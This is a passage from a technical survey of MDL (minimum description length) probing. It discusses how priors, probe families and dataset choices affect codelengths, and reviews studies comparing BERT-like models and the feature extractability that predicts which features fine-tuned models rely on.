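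K(T) is no longer small if the learning algorithm T is fitted to the labels. For example, a researcher could start the probe from weights that already solve the task. The online code would then take almost no bits, because T would already contain the information about the labels. Elmoznino and colleagues face this risk because they train a network to act as the learning algorithm, so they train it on 10,000 tasks to prevent it from simply memorising one dataset.

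The problem is milder when someone tries many settings and keeps the one with the shortest code. Alice needs only 10 bits to name one of 1,000 agreed settings, so an ordinary search does little harm, provided that every representation gets the same search.

### How a prior can favour a representation

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a codelength always depends on the prior, which a researcher can "hack" to favour certain probes. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* note that the variational codelength also depends strongly on the family of distributions used to approximate the posterior.

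The problem can also arise by accident. Suppose one number in a representation separates nouns from other words, and a second representation is identical except that all its values are a tenth as large. A probe on the second representation needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions. If training gives the important weight a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first case, the equivalent values in the second are 50 and 5. The table shows how many bits this weight takes under three Gaussian priors with mean 0.

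| Standard deviation of the prior | Original vectors, bits | Vectors a tenth as large, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 1,818 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The two representations contain the same information, and the labels take the same number of bits with either. Yet the two narrower priors favour the original vectors, and the widest favours the smaller copy. In practice, the gap under the narrowest prior would be less extreme, because training would produce a smaller weight and less confident predictions.

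The log-uniform prior described earlier is not a proper distribution, but it avoids this problem because a larger scale can make up for smaller vectors without increasing the description length.

The number of dimensions also matters. fastText word vectors have 300 dimensions and BERT's have 768, so a linear probe for 45 tags has 21,060 more weights with BERT. If the additional dimensions were useless for the task and each of their weights took 2.61 bits, as the unneeded weight did in the earlier example, they would add about 55,000 bits.

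Pimentel and Cotterell observed a related effect with a wide prior on the probe's weights, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. They scored a probe by how much better it predicts from the representation than from class frequencies alone. With very few examples of English dependency labels, the scores were positive for fastText but negative for BERT and two similar models, meaning that the probe did worse than class frequencies alone. They attribute the negative scores to large vectors combined with a weak prior, which let the probe overfit. They also used only the most probable weights instead of averaging over the posterior, which probably made the probe more overconfident.

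One proposed rule for choosing the prior is that the probe's predictions should be the same with and without the representation before it has seen any labels. This is sensible, but it doesn't determine how wide the prior should be, because any Gaussian centred on zero, including all three in the table, treats the classes alike on average.

The online code has no explicit prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues accept that it can compare very different kinds of probe, because it depends on their predictions, not their parameters. But the optimiser can act like a prior. Voita and Titov use Adam, which usually moves each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. At their learning rate of 0.001, a weight needs around 5,000 steps to get from 0 to 5, and around 50,000 to get to 50. A probe on smaller vectors needs larger weights to make equally confident predictions, so it might stop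 training before it reaches them, which would lengthen its online code.

Voita and Titov conclude that MDL probing doesn't require a search for probe settings. However, the ten settings they tested differ only in the number and size of the hidden layers. All ten probes are nonlinear and use the same optimiser, so the experiment doesn't show whether the results would hold with a different learning rate or a linear probe.

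### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues propose keeping accuracy and complexity separate instead of adding them in bits. They train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a curve. A representation is better than another if its curve is higher at every complexity, however much weight a reader gives to simplicity. They also compute the area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, but recommend publishing the curve with it.

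They argue that neither accuracy nor complexity is enough alone. Maximising accuracy turns probing into the engineering task of building the best tagger. Minimising complexity favours one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. To show this, they trained linear probes in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, with a penalty on the nuclear norm of the weight matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. Among the simplest probes, those trained on one-hot vectors were the most accurate in every language. In predicting parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity.

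Pimentel and colleagues explain that word identity is the most useful single clue for these tasks, and that a simple probe can use little else. Looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels gives 72% to 87% accuracy on parts of speech.

But the comparison probably understates the complexity of probing one-hot vectors. Pimentel and colleagues trained these vectors together with the probe but kept the other representations fixed, and the nuclear norm covers only the probe's matrix. If the vectors become ten times larger and the matrix ten times smaller, every prediction stays the same but the measured complexity falls by 90%. A codelength would have to include the trained vectors, because Bob doesn't have them. The result is a good argument against ranking representations by simplicity alone, but not evidence that one-hot vectors would give shorter codelengths.

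A curve still requires a choice of complexity measure. Pimentel and colleagues equate a prior based on the squared nuclear norm with a Gaussian prior, but the two can rank probes differently. A matrix with singular values 2 and 0 has a nuclear norm of 2, and one with singular values 1.2 and 1.2 has a nuclear norm of 2.4, so the nuclear norm favours the first. A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squared singular values, which is 4 for the first matrix and 2.88 for the second, so it favours the second.

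They also measure how accurately a probe can memorise its training data after the labels have been shuffled, which doesn't depend directly on the weights. They used this measure on a harder task, predicting a sentence's whole tree of grammatical dependencies. BERT had a larger Pareto hypervolume than fastText in four of the five languages (0.57 against 0.40 in English), and a slightly smaller one in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). They conclude that easy tasks such as part-of-speech tagging hide much of what contextual representations add.

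### Comparing codelengths from the same algorithm

Perez and colleagues accept that the choice of learning algorithm affects the codelength, so they interpret a codelength only relative to others computed with the same algorithm. Subtracting one codelength from another then cancels K(T), which is the same in both.

This works well for their tests of whether subquestions shorten the code. It works less well for probing, where the vectors themselves change and the same algorithm may suit one representation better than another.

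Suppose half of 10,000 words are nouns, and the labels mark which ones. Representation D contains two random-looking digits, each 0 or 1, and the word is a noun exactly when they differ. Neither digit is informative alone. Representation E contains a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. A linear probe can't represent the rule for D, so the labels take about 10,000 bits to encode with D and about 4,700 with E. A probe with one hidden layer can learn the rule, after which the remaining labels take almost no bits with D, while E still takes about 4,700. The two probes therefore rank D and E in opposite orders, even though each comparison uses the same algorithm for both representations.

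Elmoznino and colleagues note that changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. This is because any general-purpose language can simulate another. The difference between probe families has no such limit, because a linear probe can't simulate a hidden layer, and its disadvantage on D grows with every label.

A study that uses only one kind of probe can support a conclusion about that kind of probe, such as that a linear probe can extract parts of speech more easily from one layer than from another. That may be what the researcher wants to know, but a more general claim about the representations requires a wider family of probes.

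### Choosing the best probe for each representation

Immer and colleagues drop the requirement that all representations share a probe. They compute the Bayesian evidence for every probe in a family, and score each representation R by its best result:

score(R) = max over P of log p(y | x_R, P),

where P specifies an architecture and a prior, and x_R stands for the representations. Since higher evidence means a shorter ideal code, this amounts to giving each representation the probe that compresses its labels best. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability. One that is too flexible also does so, because it spreads its probability over many other sets of labels that it could have fitted just as well.

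The family consists of linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Each probe has a Gaussian prior. Maximising the evidence sets the prior's width separately for the weights and biases of each layer. This largely solves the scaling problem described above. With the best width for each representation, the important weight takes 3.33 bits for both the original vectors and the smaller copy.

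Immer and colleagues tested the method on 28 tasks. Twenty-four were word-level tasks, which involved predicting part of speech, tense, number, case or dependency labels in up to six languages. The other four concerned whole sentences or passages in English. For the word-level tasks, they compared multilingual BERT, fastText, vectors that encode only the word's identity, and random vectors drawn anew for every example.

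The random vectors never scored higher than the pretrained representations, and their best probe was always linear. Immer and colleagues suspect that this probe predicted only the most common class. They present the result as a solution to the problem of random baselines that score nearly as well as trained networks, but random vectors are much easier to beat than an untrained network. A vector drawn anew for every example contains no information, whereas an untrained network preserves the identity of words and some of their context. The study would be more convincing on this point if it had included untrained networks.

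The comparison between fastText and multilingual BERT was less predictable. FastText had higher evidence for tense, and for every word-level property in Turkish. BERT had higher evidence for dependency labels in every language, and for case in every language except Turkish. Immer and colleagues think fastText did better in Turkish because the language expresses much of its grammar through suffixes, and fastText builds a word's vector from vectors for its parts. Another possible reason is that fastText's vectors are less than half as long as BERT's, so a probe needs fewer weights. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

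With pretrained representations, the best probe for a word-level property usually had at least one hidden layer. Linear probes were best for every representation on two of the sentence-level tasks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and RTE (whether one text follows from another). But the evidence on these tasks was hardly higher than with random vectors. The linear probes probably did best because no probe could extract much from an average of the word vectors, not because the answers were encoded linearly.

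Even linear probes can be too flexible. When Immer and colleagues used weak regularisation on BERT's representations of German words, the gap between training and test loss widened and the evidence fell. They also tried giving every weight in a linear probe its own prior width, which effectively switched many weights off. This version leaves out part of Alice's message, because Bob can't work out the widths without the labels. Just stating which weights are off could take up to one bit per weight, or about 35,000 bits for a probe with 768 inputs and 45 tags. The main experiments set only a few widths per probe, so they leave out little.

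The evidence is also an estimate. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around the trained weights. Unlike a variational codelength, the resulting codelength may be shorter than the exact one.

An online code can also cover a family of probes. Suppose Alice averages, with equal weight, the probabilities that K probes assign to the whole label sequence. The average is at least 1/K times the best probe's probability, so the code is at most log₂ K bits longer than the best probe's, which is 3 bits for eight probes.

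Li and colleagues found that this simple average gave much longer codes than switching between probes as the dataset grows. In their method, the chance of a switch at label t is proportional to 1/t, so switches become rarer. They applied it to image representations on 19 datasets, with linear probes and probes with up to seven hidden layers. For everyday photographs, the preferred probe usually had no more than one hidden layer. For tasks such as counting objects or judging distances, it usually had between two and seven. A study with only linear probes would have underestimated how well those properties can be predicted from the representations.

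Li and colleagues also argue that accuracy rankings are inconsistent because they depend on the probe. One of six networks ranked third with linear probes and fifth with deeper ones. However, by their significance test, two networks differ only if their average ranks are at least about 1.9 apart, and the networks that changed places were closer than that. The result shows that small differences in accuracy are unreliable, but not that changing the probe reversed a clear ranking.

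### Fixing the choice in advance

The safest approach is to write down the probe family, the priors, the optimiser and the list of settings before computing any codelengths. The family should include a linear probe and at least two sizes each of probes with one and two hidden layers. A researcher who adds a probe after seeing the results should run it on every representation and report that it was added late.

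All the representations also need the same preprocessing. A simple method is to standardize each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This doesn't lengthen the message, because Bob has the vectors and can do the same calculation. However, it may amplify dimensions that contain only noise. Dividing all the values by a single number avoids this.

Vectors with different numbers of dimensions are harder to compare fairly. The researcher can reduce the larger ones with principal component analysis, which needs no labels and keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. Those directions may not be the ones that matter for the task, so it is better to report codelengths for both the full and reduced vectors. If fastText beats BERT only when BERT keeps all 768 dimensions, fastText's advantage probably comes from the difference in vector size.

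For each representation, the study should then report the codelength with the linear probe and with the best probe in the family. It should repeat the comparison with at least two other learning rates for an online code, or two other prior widths for a variational one, and report how many of these combinations preserve the ranking. If linear and nonlinear probes rank two representations differently, as they do for D and E, the study should report both rankings and say which kind of probe each applies to. Averaging the codelengths would hide this difference, which is the most informative part of the result.

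## Comparing layers, models and languages

Most studies that use MDL probing keep the probe the same and compare codelengths across layers of a model, models or languages. Layers of one model are the easiest to compare, because the labels and the number and size of the vectors stay the same. Models and languages usually differ in several of these.

### Where three models encode grammar

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) asked whether findings about BERT also hold for two related models, XLNet and ELECTRA. BERT learns by filling in masked words, XLNet by predicting the words of a sentence in varying orders, and ELECTRA by detecting which words another network has replaced. The researchers used versions of all three models with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and computed online codes for five of the edge probing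 tasks.

| Task | BERT, F1 / compression | XLNet, F1 / compression | ELECTRA, F1 / compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 94.18 / 15.25 | 93.93 / 14.13 | 94.77 / 16.15 |
| Named entities | 95.61 / 16.87 | 95.51 / 15.46 | 96.07 / 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 90.91 / 13.94 | 90.56 / 13.32 | 91.69 / 14.44 |
| Coreference | 91.17 / 4.58 | 91.34 / 3.97 | 92.94 / 5.88 |
| Relations | 80.63 / 3.04 | 82.07 / 2.97 | 82.41 / 3.37 |

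ELECTRA comes first on both measures, although its lead over BERT in compression on named entities is negligible. Of the other two models, XLNet has the higher F1 score on coreference and relations, but BERT has the higher compression. This mismatch may be partly due to the set-up, because the F1 scores are for a probe that uses a weighted mixture of all layers, while each compression figure is for a model's best single layer. BERT's lead in compression on relations is also small, at about 230 bits if the training set was the same 6,851 examples that Voita and Titov used.

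The main finding is that the three models encode these properties most strongly in different layers. In all three, compression rose from the first layers to the middle ones and fell towards the last, but it peaked earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the last layers of BERT and XLNet lose some grammatical information because they must recover the original words, whereas ELECTRA's task of detecting replaced words requires context right to the last layer. After they fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the properties usually became concentrated in earlier layers.

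They summarise each model's profile by a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by compression:

centre = Σ ℓ c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ),

where c(ℓ) is the compression at layer ℓ. This number moves very little. If layers 0 to 12 all had a compression of 10, the centre would be 6. Doubling compression in the last four layers would move it only to 7.1. A shift of half a layer can therefore reflect a large change in the profile, and the full curve is more informative.

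Codelength changed one conclusion about XLNet. Earlier studies had trained a single probe on a weighted sum of all layers and treated a large weight as a sign that the layer was informative. One concluded from its weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues point out that this layer's vectors are much smaller than those in the other layers, so a probe needs a large weight just to make up for their size. When they probed each layer separately, the embedding layer had relatively low compression.

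Separate probes scored by accuracy would also have avoided this mistake, so this is mostly an argument for probing one layer at a time. Differences in vector size can also affect the online code, because a probe may learn more slowly from smaller vectors. Standardising every layer's vectors would show how much of the embedding layer's low score comes from the size of its vectors.

### Models of different quality with the same codelength

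If good language models must learn grammar, better models should have shorter codelengths. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* by gradually damaging models. One was CoVe, whose vectors come from a network trained to translate English into German. They repeatedly removed some of the network's weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained it, producing a series of networks with the same architecture that translated increasingly poorly.

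Across the whole series, networks with a lower translation loss tended to have higher probing scores. Among the best networks, the relation disappeared. Regressions of the probing score on the translation loss gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.73 on four tasks.

Nikoulina and colleagues then computed online codes for phrase types, since codelength might detect differences in effort that F1 had missed. But the range of indistinguishable networks was wider with codelength than with F1, covering losses from 1.9 to 2.5. If these losses are in nats, they are equivalent to uncertainty among about 7 equally likely words for the best network in that range and 12 for the worst.

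Their explanation is that even the weaker networks in this range retain enough information for the probe to reach its best performance. CoVe's design makes this more likely, because its vectors also include GloVe word vectors, which the researchers left intact. A probe can use these however badly the translation network performs. The result shows that codelength can be insensitive to real differences between models, but "indistinguishable" here describes points on a graph, and the researchers did not test how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

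Heidenreich and Williams (2022), in *EigenNoise*, found the opposite pattern, in which the codelength of the same starting vectors changed greatly. They built word vectors from a formula that uses only word frequency rank, and compared them with GloVe and random vectors. With all the vectors frozen, the formula's vectors had longer codes than random ones on tagging and named entities. When training could also change the vectors, the codelength of the formula's vectors fell by more than half and approached GloVe's, while that of the random vectors barely fell.

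An online code remains valid when the vectors change, provided that Bob starts from the same vectors as Alice and updates them in the same way. But the codelength then measures how good a starting point the vectors are rather than what they contain, so codelengths for fixed and changing vectors belong in separate columns.

In the frozen condition, codelength and accuracy also disagreed. The formula's vectors had higher accuracy than random ones in five of the eight comparisons in Heidenreich and Williams's table. Heidenreich and Williams describe the codelengths only in words, so a reader can't tell how large the disagreement is.

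### Grammatical knowledge in trained and random encoders

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa with random copies on more grammatical properties than any of these studies did, but they measured only accuracy. They also removed the test items that a probe could answer from memory. On the remaining named-entity items from the OntoNotes corpus, a probe with one hidden layer scored 84.6% on BERT and 38.5% on its random copy. Removing such items lowered accuracy more for the random copies than for the trained models on 11 of the 17 datasets.

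On relations, BERT was ahead of its random copies by about 66% to 26% even before the filter, which removed only about 3% of the test items. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the random copies had random embeddings too.

Two tasks still gave mixed results after filtering. One is to decide whether two words are grammatically linked. On the Penn Treebank, a linear probe scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with its random copy, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% and 80.1%. The other task is to identify what a difficult pronoun refers to. A probe with a hidden layer scored 59.9% with BERT and 49.7% with its random copy, but 51.6% with RoBERTa and 50.3% with RoBERTa's random copy.

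Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not compute codelengths for any of these datasets, so their suggestion that MDL probes may be unnecessary rests on accuracy and theory. They say it should not be taken as a general criticism of the method. Codelengths would be most useful on the two mixed tasks, where the final accuracies are close, because they could show whether the trained model makes the labels easier to learn.

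### Comparing seven languages

In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) asked whether a network that learns to inflect words also learns the properties of speech sounds. In English, the task would be to turn "hug" and the instruction "past tense" into "hugged". They trained a small Transformer on phonetic transcriptions in seven languages and probed it for features such as voicing, which distinguishes "b" from "p". Each feature has three possible labels: present, absent or irrelevant.

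They used the online code with a probe of two hidden layers of 100 units each. They found that where a feature appears depends on how far its influence reaches. In Turkish, a "p" at the end of a word can become "b" before a suffix, and the features involved had relatively high compression in the vectors for individual sounds. Vowel harmony, which requires vowels to match throughout a word, was clearer in the encoder's output, where each vector also reflects the surrounding sounds. In the sound vectors of the inflection networks, length in Hungarian had the highest compression of any feature in any language.

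A network trained only to copy words did as well as the inflection network on the sound vectors, and sometimes better. A network therefore doesn't need to learn to inflect for these features to appear.

The ranking of languages is less secure than the contrast within each language, because of how Astrach and Pinter built the dataset. A language has only a few dozen sounds, so they combined vectors from several training runs and included each example three times. Separately trained networks may encode the same feature in different directions, so the probe may have to learn it again for each run, which lowers compression. Repeating examples raises compression, because the probe can memorise them. Shuffled labels gave compression below 1 in every case, but this control can reveal the effect of repetition only if the researcher shuffles the labels before copying the examples.

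Astrach and Pinter also weighted the loss by the inverse frequency of each class. Suppose that three labels make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data. A probe that ignores the vectors and always predicts these frequencies uses 0.92 bits per label, compared with 1.58 for the uniform code, which gives a compression of 1.72. If the measured loss gives every class the same total weight, the same prediction uses 2.32 bits, and no probe that ignores the vectors can reach a compression above 1.

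The weights therefore remove the advantage of a skewed label distribution, which helps when the skew differs between languages. But a weighted sum is no longer the length of a message that Alice could send, and it can't be compared with an unweighted codelength from another study.

### Predicting a model's answers from highlighted words

The online code can also score inputs other than a network's internal vectors. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* applies it to highlight explanations, which score each word of a prompt by its importance to the model's answer. The researchers gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. They tested whether the importance scores reveal if an answer came from the passage or from the model's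 earlier knowledge.

The probe's input x is a list of the five highest importance scores in the passage, and its label y is the source of the answer. In prompts with two passages, x contains five scores from each, and y is the passage that the model used.

1. Shuffle the examples and train a probe with two layers on the first 10 percent.
2. Measure the bits needed for the next 10 labels, then update the probe on those 10 examples.
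3. Continue in batches of 10 to the end of the data.
4. Repeat everything with ten different shuffles and average the results.

The score is the average number of bits per example, and a study should state whether that average includes the initial labels. For example, with 1,000 examples, the probe starts with 100 and then encodes the other 900 in 90 batches. If it averages 0.70 bits on those 900, they take 630 bits. Sending Bob the first 100 labels takes another 100 bits, which raises the average to 0.73 bits per example.

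The researchers tested four explanation methods on five models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two methods did best. One removes each word in turn and measures the effect on the answer. The other, introduced in the study, finds the attention head that contributes most to the answer and highlights the words it attends to. Two popular alternatives, based on gradients and on attention in the last layer, revealed little.

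The study also ranked the methods by an estimate of mutual information, and codelength confirmed that ranking. By that estimate, word removal reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer by about 20% when there was one contradictory passage, and the new method reduced it by 16.5%. The codelengths are important support because the estimate looks biased. It treats the label frequencies among the five most similar examples as probabilities. Even if the scores were pure noise, five random neighbours would often agree by chance, and with balanced labels the apparent reduction would average about 17%. (The two weaker methods score about 9%, so the actual calculation may differ from the published description.) The online code avoids this bias because, on average, a probe can't beat the class-frequency code when its inputs are noise.

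Bits per example still need a reference point. If a model answers from the passage half the time, the class-frequency code takes 1 bit per example, but if it does so 90% of the time, that code takes only 0.47. A score of 0.5 would be good in the first case but slightly worse than the class-frequency code in the second.

### Few results on current language models

Few codelengths have been published for current large language models. The highlight study includes two Qwen2.5 models, but it measures explanations of their answers, not their layers. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) computes codelengths from frozen representations, with replay streams and a control task, but Chronos is a time-series forecasting model. Many of the detailed layer comparisons use older models. *SocioProbe* (2022), for example, covers RoBERTa, DeBERTa and multilingual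 models on seven tasks and reports means and standard deviations over five runs.

Layer-by-layer probing remains common. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 evaluations on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Taking vectors from a normalisation step 60% of the way through the network, instead of from the final layer, improved performance on 21 of 24 tasks. The study measures task performance, so it can't show whether probes trained on those vectors also need fewer labels or can be simpler. We therefore don't know whether the layer patterns found with codelengths in BERT and similar models hold for today's models.

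### When two scores are comparable

Compression corrects only for the length of the uniform code, so it still depends on the size of the dataset. Representation B from the worked example has a compression of 1.63 after 800 labels, 2.71 after 1,600 and 4.27 after 3,200, because the early blocks take many bits and a larger dataset spreads them over more labels. *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports compression because codelength depends on the size of the dataset, and Fayyaz and colleagues say that compression eliminates this effect, but the example shows that it doesn't. Datasets for different languages should therefore be cut to the same number of labels before the languages are compared.

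Compression also depends on the number of classes, which sets the length of the uniform code. The English Web Treebank has two sets of part-of-speech tags, one with 17 tags and one with 50. If a probe needed 0.2 bits per label for either set, compression would be 20 with the first and 28 with the second. Counting tags that never occur also raises compression. If a researcher counts 64 possible tags when only 45 appear, the uniform code grows from 5.49 to 6 bits per label and compression rises by about 9%, with almost no change to the message.

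Class balance has a similar effect. In the OntoNotes coreference data, 78% of the test pairs are labeled "no". If the training pairs have the same balance, ELECTRA's score would fall from 5.88 to 4.4 when measured against the class-frequency code.

Vector size affects the probe but not the reference code. Fayyaz and colleagues' probe begins with a trainable layer that reduces every vector to 256 numbers, so the rest of the probe is the same size for any model. But the first layer needs 196,608 weights for vectors of 768 numbers and 262,144 for vectors of 1,024. All three models they compared have vectors of the same size, so this didn't affect their comparison, but it would affect one between small and large versions of a model.

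Models also split rare words into pieces in different ways. If a study labels every piece and one model turns 1,000 words into 1,300 pieces, there are 1,300 labels to send for that model instead of 1,000. Compression corrects for the number of labels, but not for the fact that the extra ones all come from split words, which may be harder or easier to label than average. Giving each word one label and one vector is better, as long as the study states whether that vector comes from the first piece, an average or a learned combination. The problem is greater across languages, because a model may split words much more often in one language than in another.

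These differences make it risky to compare numbers from separate papers. Voita and Titov's online code for relations at ELMo's layer 2 gives a compression of 3.3, higher than the 3.04 for BERT. The training split, the block boundaries or the vector size could account for such a small difference, so it doesn't show that ELMo encodes relations better than BERT.

### Labels that are not categories

The standard form of MDL probing needs a fixed set of K classes, because the uniform code uses log₂ K bits per label and the probe must give every possible label a probability. Nikoulina and colleagues say they could not apply it directly to a structural probe, which predicts how many steps apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. Such a probe transforms the words' vectors and uses the squared distance between them as its prediction. If it outputs 2.3 and the true distance is 2, the error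 is 0.3, but the probe has not given 2 a probability, so there is no codelength.

A researcher could add a rule that turns the output into probabilities. For example, each whole number d from 1 upwards could get a probability proportional to exp(−(d − 2.3)²/2σ²). With σ = 0.5, the correct distance of 2 would get a probability of 0.67 and take 0.58 bits to encode. The codelength would then depend on the chosen rule and on σ, which Alice and Bob would have to agree on or learn from earlier blocks.

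Another difficulty is that the distances within a sentence aren't independent. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, and sending a distance between 1 and 19 for each takes 807 bits with the uniform code. But 20 words can form only 20¹⁸ different trees, so identifying the tree, which determines every distance, takes at most 78 bits. Compression measured against 807 bits would look far too high for any code that used the tree's structure. It is simpler to switch to a classification task, such as labelling the type of link between two words.

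Labels that are measurements, such as speed or temperature, also need a probability rule and a stated precision. Finer rounding adds bits to every label, which changes the ratio of codelengths even when the predictions stay the same.

### What a report must state

Even the word "compression" is ambiguous. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) defines it as the online codelength divided by the uniform one, the reverse of the usual ratio, so lower values are better. For another researcher to reproduce a published number, the report needs to give:

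- the exact model version, the layer, any scaling of the vectors, and how pieces of words become one vector;
- the dataset version and split, the number of labels, the count for each class, and any repeated or resampled examples;
- the code, with its block boundaries and the cost of the first block, or its prior and the method of approximation;
- the probe's architecture, optimiser, learning rate, stopping rule and any loss weights, including which labels the stopping rule used;
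- the number of random orders and seeds, with the mean and spread of the results;
- the measured, uniform and class-frequency codelengths in bits, and the formula for compression.

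## Testing whether codelength predicts what a model does

A short codelength means that a probe can easily learn a property from a model's representations. It doesn't mean that the model uses the property, because the calculation involves only the representations and the labels. It leaves out the later layers, which may ignore much of the information in the representations when producing an answer.

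Two models can have the same codelength and behave differently. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using frozen representations from RoBERTa. The predictions were less biased when the training data had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The codelength of gender could not change, since RoBERTa's representations were the same whichever data the classifier was trained on.

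### Removing a property to see whether it matters

To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove the property from the representations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until a linear probe does barely better than guessing the most common class. Deleting any directions can lower the model's performance, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

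They applied the method to BERT's final representations, from which BERT predicted the correct word 94% of the time before any deletion.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion, % | Word prediction without the property, % | Word prediction without random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
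| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find phrase boundaries quite accurately, but removing them didn't make word prediction worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance to word prediction (0.09). Six properties are too few to establish whether accuracy predicts importance, and the number of deleted directions varies greatly between them. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions destroys most of the vector whatever the property.

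The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the table's results. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries after all.

### Which feature a model learns to use

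Codelength is more useful for predicting what a model will come to rely on during further training. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied tasks in which a target feature always predicts the label correctly and a spurious feature often accompanies it. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "no" governs "ever". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because "not" is inside the relative clause and doesn't govern "ever". A model could learn that a negation word must govern "ever", or it could just check whether the sentence contains a negation word.

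They created 20 such pairs of features and fine-tuned five models on each. In the first 2,000 training examples, the two features were always both present or both absent. They then added examples with only the spurious feature, making up between 0% and 50% of the data, and recorded the smallest share at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. They compared this share with relative extractability, the codelength of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature.

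| Model | Rank correlation between relative extractability and the share needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the target feature was to extract, the less evidence a model needed to use it. At the highest ratios, models used the target feature even when the training data did not favor it.

However, part of this correlation follows from how the target's codelength was measured. Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier to separate examples with both features from examples with only the spurious one, and a fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction to stop relying on the spurious feature. The spurious feature's codelength avoids this problem, and it still predicted the share well on its own for BERT (−0.71) and RoBERTa (−0.73), but not for T5 (−0.27). A second problem is that they trained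 the whole model when computing codelengths, instead of probing frozen representations.

Some of the ratios also reflect overconfident probes. In an experiment on 200,000 artificial sequences, the hardest target feature took 398 kilobits to encode, about twice the length of the uniform code. Lovering and colleagues add that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. One could test this by training a model so that the target is easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs less evidence.

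In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards. The model earned a reward for continuing a film review positively if the target feature was present in the prompt, and negatively otherwise. For three tasks with increasingly hard target features, prompts with only the spurious feature had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model handled them well. The model never saw prompts with only the target feature during training, and its results on them were mixed. For most tasks, extra evidence against the spurious feature did not teach the model to rely on the target. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the findings apply only to runs that passed this check.

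Extractability is thus one of several influences, along with the amount of evidence and the size of the dataset. Marty and colleagues theorize that a network relies on a simple but unreliable feature until it has enough data for a better feature to save more bits than its longer description adds.

### Debiasing that makes a bias easier to extract

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) usually found that a shortcut became easier to extract from a model that had stopped relying on it, though one might expect the opposite. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Models trained on such data learn shortcuts, such as answering that a sentence follows whenever all its words occur in the other.

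The debiasing methods use a second, weaker model to capture the shortcut. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the weaker model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that is easy for the weaker model (p = 0.9) gets a weight of 0.01, and a harder one (p = 0.4) gets 0.36. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut doesn't solve.

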